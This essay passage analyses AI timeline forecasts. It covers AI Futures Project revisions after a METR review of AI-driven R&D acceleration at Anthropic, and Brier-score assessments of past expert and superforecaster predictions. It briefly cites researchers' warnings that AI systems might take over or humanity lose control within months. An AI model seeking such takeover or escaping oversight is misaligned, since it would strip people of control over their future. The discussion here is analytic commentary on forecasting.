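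The project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which an intelligence explosion happens in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that the other authors' medians were later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been a nuisance. Many readers mistook it for the authors' median date. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put over half of the total probability after 2028.

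The authors moved their dates later after publishing the scenario, then earlier in April 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved them slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. For their automated coder dates, they assumed that companies would go as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
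| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters' 10% dates span five months, and their 90% dates span forty years. They largely agreed on how soon an automated coder could arrive, but not on how long it might take if the work went badly.

They had previously relied on METR's time horizons, the length of task that an AI model can complete. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder, and people disagree about whether the trend will speed up. In August they added two methods, one that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and one that extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. All three gave similar dates.

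The authors prefer the uplift method. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the method tracks the uplift minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. If *u* is the uplift today, *U* the uplift at which an automated coder exists and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

T = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one. That quantity must therefore grow 19-fold, from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier.

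Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study published in February 2026 found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, these figures give the following dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Automated coder |
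|---|---|
| 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | May 2029 |
| 2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

Using the highest figure instead of the lowest moves the date by about two and a half years. The doubling time has a more direct effect, since doubling it doubles the wait. Kokotajlo based his partly on the Anthropic surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, implying a doubling about every two months. He lengthened it to three and a half months because the latest model was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five months out of deference to colleagues. The surveys would make the doubling time too short if staff exaggerated the benefit more as they grew more excited, though exaggeration by a constant factor would not affect it.

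### What METR found at Anthropic

Three months later, a report from METR changed the authors' minds. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR's researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

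METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

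Unreleased models affect this result. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen. Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace.

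METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. That removes one of the explanations Todd had offered in the spring for a leap in Anthropic's scores. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he had doubted that AI was already speeding up its own development. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

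The 80% figure is the least secure number in the report. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on this point, which matters most for forecasts because acceleration that comes from AI may cause further acceleration.

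In informal Slack polls, employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers, and because faster employees do not speed up the whole company by the same factor, since experiments also need computing power. For instance, if progress rose only with the square root of researchers' output, doubling the pace would require four times the output.

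METR also warned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. For example, if the index rose by 12 points a year before October 2025 and by 23 afterwards, the later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, but if the normal pace was 15 points, it was only about 1.5 times the normal pace. METR saw no evidence, however, of an obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the review.

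### From METR's report to 2027

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The post's subtitle, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, sounds more certain than these figures.

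They calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. In August, the probability of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's model, the authors' most aggressive.

An event this unlikely can justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a fast world and 90% to a slow one, and such an acceleration had a 30% chance of appearing by November in the fast world and a 1% chance in the slow one. Its overall chance was then 3.9%, and its appearance raises the probability of the fast world from 10% to 77%. The revision should be smaller if the measurement may be wrong, and METR's range goes down to 1.3. At 1.3, with the same 80% share, AI would account for an acceleration of only 1.24.

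The authors used six methods to date a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | What it extends or simulates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's growing ability to judge which research is worth doing | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
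| Uplift per index point | The extra speed-up that comes with each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI that improves its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

For the filtered model, the authors kept only the futures simulated by their existing model that had a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027. When the authors also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the median became later, because the simulations that met both conditions were speeding up less sharply.

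The six results are close together but not independent. Several rely on Anthropic's data, the research-taste method is a simplified version of the full model, and the filtered model uses the unusual runs of a model that had just made a poor prediction. The authors tried to find out what had gone wrong with that model but reached no strong conclusion. They also wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

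Kokotajlo's date is now back where it was in the summer of 2024, but 2027 was then about three years away. The condition about a slowdown also matters more now. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Because the forecast assumes no slowdown, nobody will be able to tell whether it was right if the companies do slow down and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

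### How others responded

Zvi accepted that dates should move earlier but thought the authors had moved them too far. In November he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said that, without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He was puzzled that so many people had changed their minds because of the METR report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for some time. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The low end of METR's range is consistent with Greenblatt's forecast.

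Benjamin Todd, who had been doubtful in the spring, now extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures that its Claude models would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automate almost all of it by the end of that year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take over within six to 12 months. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. These last two statements are about control, so they aren't forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. An OpenAI employee known as roon also pointed out that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

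In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objected to the kind of evidence that such forecasts use, comparing METR's time horizons and the *AI 2027* scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that the tasks AI could reliably complete were much shorter in real research than in benchmarks, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong. From June to October 2026, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time also grew far more slowly than either METR's time horizons or *AI 2027* would suggest.

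Naam's criticism applies most directly to the time-horizon method, which the project had already stopped using on its own. It applies less directly to the November forecast, which starts from the pace of Anthropic's progress. Naam used little Anthropic data because the company has released less detail than OpenAI. But Anthropic's index also comes from benchmarks. If the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, a doubling of the index's growth could mean much less than a doubling of useful research ability.

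The AI Futures project's new dates are also much earlier than the LEAP panel's date of 2050 for AGI. The project gave roughly even odds that AI able to outperform the top experts, a harder target than LEAP's, would arrive before 2028. METR's report appeared between the two forecasts, but it can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years on its own.

### Laboratory staff and academics

Interviews conducted by Field and colleagues a year before METR's review help explain why people inside and outside the laboratories have different expectations. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, including seven at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to progress from assisting programmers to doing research on its own. Most of the company researchers thought steady improvement of existing methods could achieve this, while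 academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and many thought deciding would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI models tend to learn what is typical. The AI Futures forecasters now measure progress in this ability, which they call research taste, and expect it to reach the required level in 2027.

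The two groups also work in different cultures. All the company researchers said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI that improves itself, and that their leaders encouraged this. One company researcher said that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding, and a doctoral student said that anyone who raises it in academia risks looking like a crank. One professor said that academics who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Academic caution is therefore not a neutral baseline for judging the views of company researchers.

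Field and colleagues found ten of their interviewees through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations, so the sample was not random. The first author alone devised the categories for the answers. The two groups had only seven and nine people, so the interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many people disagree.

### Better information or commercial interest?

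Laboratory staff may expect powerful AI sooner because they see it first. METR's review supports this explanation, since the models behind much of the measured acceleration were unreleased and outsiders could not have detected the change as clearly. METR's researchers had not expected the acceleration, but after seeing the data they came to roughly the same view as Anthropic's own staff. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

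The companies also profit when investors believe that powerful AI is near. Anthropic was planning what might be the largest public share offering ever in the same month that METR's report appeared. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that laboratories need to raise another $20 billion every year and must manage investors' expectations. According to The Random Archivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors on an October earnings call that he expected AI to speed up the company's development further over the next 12 months.

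Commercial interest doesn't always favour bold claims. Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI doubles the pace of its research, so it also has a reason not to report reaching that point. In August its public statement made progress look slower than its private data did. It told the public that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

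Laboratory staff can give earlier dates without being dishonest, because people who believe strongly in rapid progress are more likely to join a laboratory. Former employees could help separate the explanations, since they have seen the work from inside and have less reason to promote it. The four former employees in Field and colleagues' sample held mixed views, but they are too few to settle the question.

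METR's review supports the information explanation for one claim, that research at Anthropic has sped up. METR did not forecast when human-level AI would arrive. The AI Futures forecasters reached 2027 by extrapolating from a faster pace, and laboratory staff who give similar dates must also extrapolate. Access to unreleased models helps them judge how fast AI is improving now, but it helps much less in judging whether that pace will last.

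## How accurate were the forecasts that have come due?

Nobody can yet score most forecasts of human-level AI, because their median dates are still in the future. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without outcomes, researchers cannot check whether events that forecasters call 50% likely happen about half the time.

But researchers and forecasters have also predicted smaller events whose dates have passed. Some of these predictions were about scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Others were about practical abilities, such as folding laundry, or about adoption, such as whether hospitals would stop needing radiologists. A forecaster who is right about benchmarks may still be wrong about jobs, so it makes sense to judge these kinds of forecasts separately.

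### The milestones of the 2016 survey

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 milestones as well as HLMI. A milestone counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year, whether or not it chose to. AI Impacts asked a random subset of the respondents about each milestone, and only 24 about StarCraft. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, combined the answers in the same way as for HLMI. Together, the respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, or by the middle of 2026.

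Levermore (2023) assessed all 32 as of February 2023. The table gives the combined median forecasts for ten of them, with his assessments and some later evidence.

| Milestone | Median forecast | First met | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 | The program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore's ruling |
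| Beat the best *StarCraft II* players at least half the time | 2022 | Disputed | The program AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play | 2023 | Disputed | AI Impacts thought it probably feasible before 2021, but Levermore ruled it unmet |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert who has internet access | 2023 | By February 2023 | Levermore's ruling |
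| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2024 | By February 2023 | Levermore's ruling |
| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Disputed | ChatGPT (November 2022) or GPT-4 (March 2023), if either counts |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2027 | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore's ruling |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Unclear, but probably since 2025 | AI reached gold-medal standard at the school-level olympiad in July 2025 |
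| Routinely prove new theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Not met by February 2023 | An apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, not yet validated |

The ruling on the essay milestone matters most because it determines whether researchers' forecasts were about right or three years too late. To meet the milestone, an AI had to write an essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), ChatGPT and GPT-4 did this. Levermore ruled three months after ChatGPT's release that the milestone had not been met. Both rulings are defensible because what earns "high grades" depends on the school and the teacher.

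AlphaStar had beaten professional StarCraft players, but the milestone required it to win at least half its games against the very best. In *Atari early*, AI Impacts thought AI was close, though nobody had tested the prediction exactly as worded.

The Atari milestone is even harder to score, because people also disagree about what the forecast was. Levermore used the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question, which gave an even chance within five years, by 2021. AI Impacts cited a 10% chance by 2021 and an even chance by 2026. The combined curve crosses 50% after 6.6 years, in early 2023. AI either met the milestone early or missed its date, depending on which forecast and which ruling one accepts.

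Forecasts are also hard to check because laboratories may never attempt some tasks that they could do. Researchers expected AI to beat the best *Angry Birds* players by 2019, and Levermore found no sign of it in 2023, but few companies gain anything from winning at the game. He counted only publicly reported achievements, so he thought his total was probably too low.

He judged that AI had moved faster than researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, companies have since published videos of robots folding clothes, but the laundry milestone also requires robots to work as fast as a shop employee. In 2016, researchers expected robots to reach that milestone in 5.6 years. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report, researchers still expected it within the next ten years.

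The largest errors are probably in mathematics. AI's gold medal at the 2025 olympiad does not settle the Putnam milestone, because the olympiad is a contest for school students, but it is hard to believe that AI will need until 2050 to reach that milestone. In 2023 researchers expected AI to prove publishable theorems in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, in 2050. If mathematicians validate the proof of September 2026, the second forecast was 24 years too late. One proof would still not meet the 2016 milestone for publishable theorems, which requires a machine to choose and prove them routinely and without help.

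### What does a Brier score of 0.21 mean?

Levermore gave the researchers a Brier score, a standard measure of how far probabilities are from what happened. For each forecast, take the probability *p*, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better.

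He judged the forecasts as they stood 5.5 years after the survey. February 2023 was about 6.5 years after it, but an ability that a laboratory shows today was already "feasible" up to a year ago. He then rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, the points that respondents had given, and rounded anything below 10% up to 10%. His table of results allows the whole calculation:

| Probability | Outcome | Milestones | Squared error | Total |
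|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Not met | 18 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 10% | Met | 6 | 0.81 | 4.86 |
| 50% | Either | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 90% | Met | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All | | 32 | | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives 0.21. More than two thirds of the error comes from six milestones that AI met after researchers had given them a small chance. These milestones include transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions.

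Levermore calls this a fairly good result. He estimated that the researchers expected about nine milestones to be met, and he counted ten. The score worsened to about 0.27 when he made every forecast 1.5 times slower and to 0.29 when he made them all 1.5 times faster, so the overall pace was about right.

The score is weaker evidence that researchers knew which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 would be met, and who gave each one a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore tested the order by randomly reassigning the same forecasts among the milestones, which gave 0.31. But he did this only once, and his result was higher than the average over all possible reassignments, which is 0.27. Researchers did have some idea of the order, but they lost most of the benefit by giving low probabilities to some of the tasks that AI learned first.

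The disputed rulings affect the score less than one might expect. Changing the rulings on StarCraft and Atari would not change the score, because a 50% forecast adds 0.25 whether or not the milestone was met. Counting the essay milestone as met would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Levermore's test also came early. Fifteen of the 32 milestones had a median of exactly ten years on the question format he used, so in 2023 he could check only whether researchers had been right to think them unlikely so soon. The occupations will follow. Researchers expected machines to be able to drive trucks by 2027 and to do a retail salesperson's job by 2031. (One table in the 2017 paper seems to list the occupations in the wrong order. It puts truck driving 41 years away for North American respondents, which fits the paper's date for surgeons.)

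### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group paid forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems for which a model must produce its own answer. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether AI could classify deliberately distorted images and recognise actions in short videos. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) explains that the group asked for full probability distributions so that it could check whether the results fell within the range forecasters thought likely.

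| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57% | About 68% |

The best MATH score was about 7% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by about six percentage points in ten months, but it rose by about 43. Many had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The MMLU forecast was off by only 11 points, but that result was also very unlikely according to the forecasts. The results for the image and video benchmarks were less surprising.

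The forecasters predicted 52% on MATH by 2025. Steinhardt wrote in 2021 that this surprised him, because he was not sure even the top of his own range would have reached 50%. A Google model reached that level three years early.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats the claim that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The evidence for 2022 is thin because no group of researchers had registered predictions in advance. Steinhardt relied on his own expectations and conversations with colleagues.

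He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares them with those of the forecasters he had paid, Metaculus users and participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The results were near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He also thought that machine-learning researchers surveyed in late 2022 had done reasonably well, while the forecasters he had paid had again predicted scores that were too low. Researchers seem to have learned from the first surprise, which is encouraging for forecasts one year ahead but shows little about forecasts for 2047.

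### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament for four months in 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and similar risks. They forecast alone and then in teams, and the institute gave prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Questions about dates as distant as 2100 can't be resolved in time to pay the winners, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for them, which rewards participants for predicting the answers of other skilled forecasters.

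One question asked when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Group | Forecasters | Median date | 5% date | 95% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 | 2035 | 2120 |
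| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 | 2029 | 2097 |
| AI experts only | 9 | 2046 | 2029 | 2100 |

When forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus crowd predicted 2040 for its strong AGI question. The superforecasters' date was twenty years later, even though their target was somewhat easier because it didn't require an AI to build a model car. Several teams cited the poor record of earlier AI forecasts as a reason for late dates, and one thought Metaculus users were habitually too optimistic about AI.

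Despite discussion, the spread of the AI experts' median dates grew by 35% during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by 38%. The superforecasters may simply have conformed to one another, as can happen in a Delphi study.

Some of the long-range answers also contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that transformative AI, defined as the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year, would arrive before 2070, but only 3% that such growth would happen before 2100. The AI experts gave 15% and 5%, respectively. An event cannot be less likely to happen by a later date, so people were probably reacting to the phrase "transformative AI" in one question and to a plain description of growth in the other.

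None of these dates has passed, but the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions are now known. Four of the 38 concerned AI test results, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
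| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. However, the four results are not independent, because methods that make a model better at competition problems help with both MATH and the olympiad. A single unexpected advance in these methods may explain two of the misses.

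Over all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and climate specialists expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

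Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. The median of the whole group's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

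The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show them whose long-range forecasts to trust, but they found almost no correlation between it and views about catastrophe by 2100. The next test comes in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

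### Resolved forecasts from the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel, LEAP, has had the same difficulty with benchmarks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for 2030.

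The forecast was clearly too low, but the apparent five-year error amounts to a difference of about three problems. The set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. According to a note below the institute's post, the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems to those that some model could already solve. The problems also change from quarter to quarter, so a later model may score lower on a harder set.

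Panelists disagreed widely about this benchmark. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, and the median does not show how accurate their forecasts were.

In April and May 2026, LEAP respondents forecast the longest METR time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April.

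| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast and was within half an hour of the other forecasts, with almost eight months to go.

The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months. The published figure doubled in less than three weeks, but this overstates the pace, because the figure changes only when METR reports on a new model. Panelists who answered in April could not have known that METR was about to report a model with twice the horizon. Still, the medians could have been right only if there had been almost no further progress between May and December.

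### *AI 2027*, Kurzweil and expired individual claims

All the forecasts that have proved too slow so far came from panels and crowds. The *AI 2027* scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what happened in 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later raised to about 75%.

The scenario was published in April 2025, so an event it places at the end of 2027 is 32 months after publication. If the ratio stays constant, that event would take 49 months at 65% of the scenario's pace and arrive in May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and arrive around November 2028. The ratio may change, however, and the group based its November 2026 revision on evidence that progress has since sped up.

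Forecasters may grade themselves generously, as Ray Kurzweil's case shows. Stuart Armstrong, who had analysed the MIRI database, recruited volunteers to grade the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book. They rated a little over 40% true or mostly true, while Kurzweil put his own success rate at 86%. In a later exercise, Armstrong's volunteers accepted only about a quarter of the book's predictions for 2019 and called more than half plainly false. Many of the predictions were about computers and gadgets in general, so they are only partly a record of AI forecasting. But the 2019 predictions did worse than the 2009 ones, mostly because events came more slowly than Kurzweil had said.

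AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects prominent public predictions and rules on them. By September 2026 it had settled five of eleven and counted one as correct:

| Person | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | An AI wins olympiad gold by 2025 | Hit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Deep learning outperforms radiologists by 2021 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed |
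| Elon Musk | AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed |

The website chooses the "loudest" claims, so the one-in-five figure doesn't estimate how often people are right about AI. It also uses language models to check its verdicts, and some of those verdicts should be rechecked.

Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023 and there was still a shortage in 2025. Those figures show that his advice was bad, since jobs for radiologists remained plentiful. They don't show whether software could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is what he predicted.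 He would be wrong about the technology if hospitals kept their radiologists because the software was worse than it looked in tests, but they may have kept them because radiologists do other work as well or because the law requires a doctor's signature.

Amodei's prediction is ambiguous in a different way, because the share of code that AI writes could mean the share at his own company, at technology companies or worldwide, and these can differ enormously in the same month. Altman's prediction depends on what it means for a program to join the workforce. Both predictions were about use, which can be counted once the group is defined. Musk's was about ability, and hardly anyone would say that AI had surpassed every human by the end of 2025.

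Yudkowsky's success came from a bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky could take his side of the bet without expecting this result, as long as he thought it more likely than Christiano did. Calling his forecast a "hit" therefore gives him slightly too much credit, although he judged the odds better than the superforecasters who gave the same event a 2.3% chance.

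### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks, as they did with MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, the olympiad and LiveCodeBench Pro. Two other records fit this pattern less well. By 2023 AI had met about as many of the 2016 milestones as researchers expected. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus. An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on the site in 2021 found weak, inconclusive evidence that its users had expected faster progress than occurred, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023).

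The choice of benchmarks explains some of the difference. Researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models, and forecasters are usually asked about them while scores are low. When models scored 7% on MATH, a forecast of 12.7% could be too low by as much as 87 points but too high by at most 13. Companies then work on the benchmarks that people watch. Nobody worked on *Angry Birds* in the same way, and progress there was slower than forecast.

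The failed predictions about adoption come from a few people who volunteered them, often people who lead AI companies or helped to invent the technology, whereas the benchmark forecasts come from panels that were asked for them. Comparing Altman on AI agents with superforecasters on MATH therefore means comparing two kinds of people as well as two kinds of event. *AI 2027* supports the view that the kind of forecaster matters, because its forecasts for 2025 overestimated even measurable progress in AI.

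The persuasion tournament gives a fairer comparison, since the same superforecasters answered questions about both technical progress and deployment. They underestimated progress on all four AI tests and overestimated progress on the price of hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide, which depend on building plants and finding customers. This supports the idea that forecasters expect technical progress too late and deployment too early, but only two of the questions concern deployment, and neither is about AI. Forecasts of when companies will use AI in place of workers may turn out differently, because a hospital or an office can install a program much faster than an energy company can build a plant.

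## What can a record of unfulfilled predictions prove?

Nobody can fairly score predictions of when human-level AI will arrive until it does, because before then only the predictions that were too early can be shown to be wrong.

By 2022, 59% of the answers to the 1972 poll had failed. The people who chose more than 50 years could not be proved wrong by any wait, however long. The list of failed answers in 2026 is the same whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2300, although the sizes of the errors would be very different. If it arrives in 2030, those who chose 50 years will have been only eight years out, and anyone who chose more than 50 with two centuries in mind will have been much further out. If it arrives in 2300, even two centuries will have been too short.

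A group of forecasters with no bias toward early or late dates would look just as bad. If 100 forecasters each name a different year from 2001 to 2100, and human-level AI arrives on the first day of 2051, then 50 of the predictions are too early and 49 are too late. But a critic who checks the record at the end of 2030 will find 30 failed predictions, all of them too optimistic.

Asking for probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three people in 1972 gave human-level AI a 50%, a 10% and a 0% chance of arriving by 1992. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.01 and 0, so the person who ruled it out scores best. If he keeps saying 0%, he will have a perfect score until human-level AI arrives, and then get the worst possible score on the question that covers that year.

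### The forecaster who always says twenty years

The failures do carry some information, and a simple model shows how much. Suppose an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for its chance of happening within T years:

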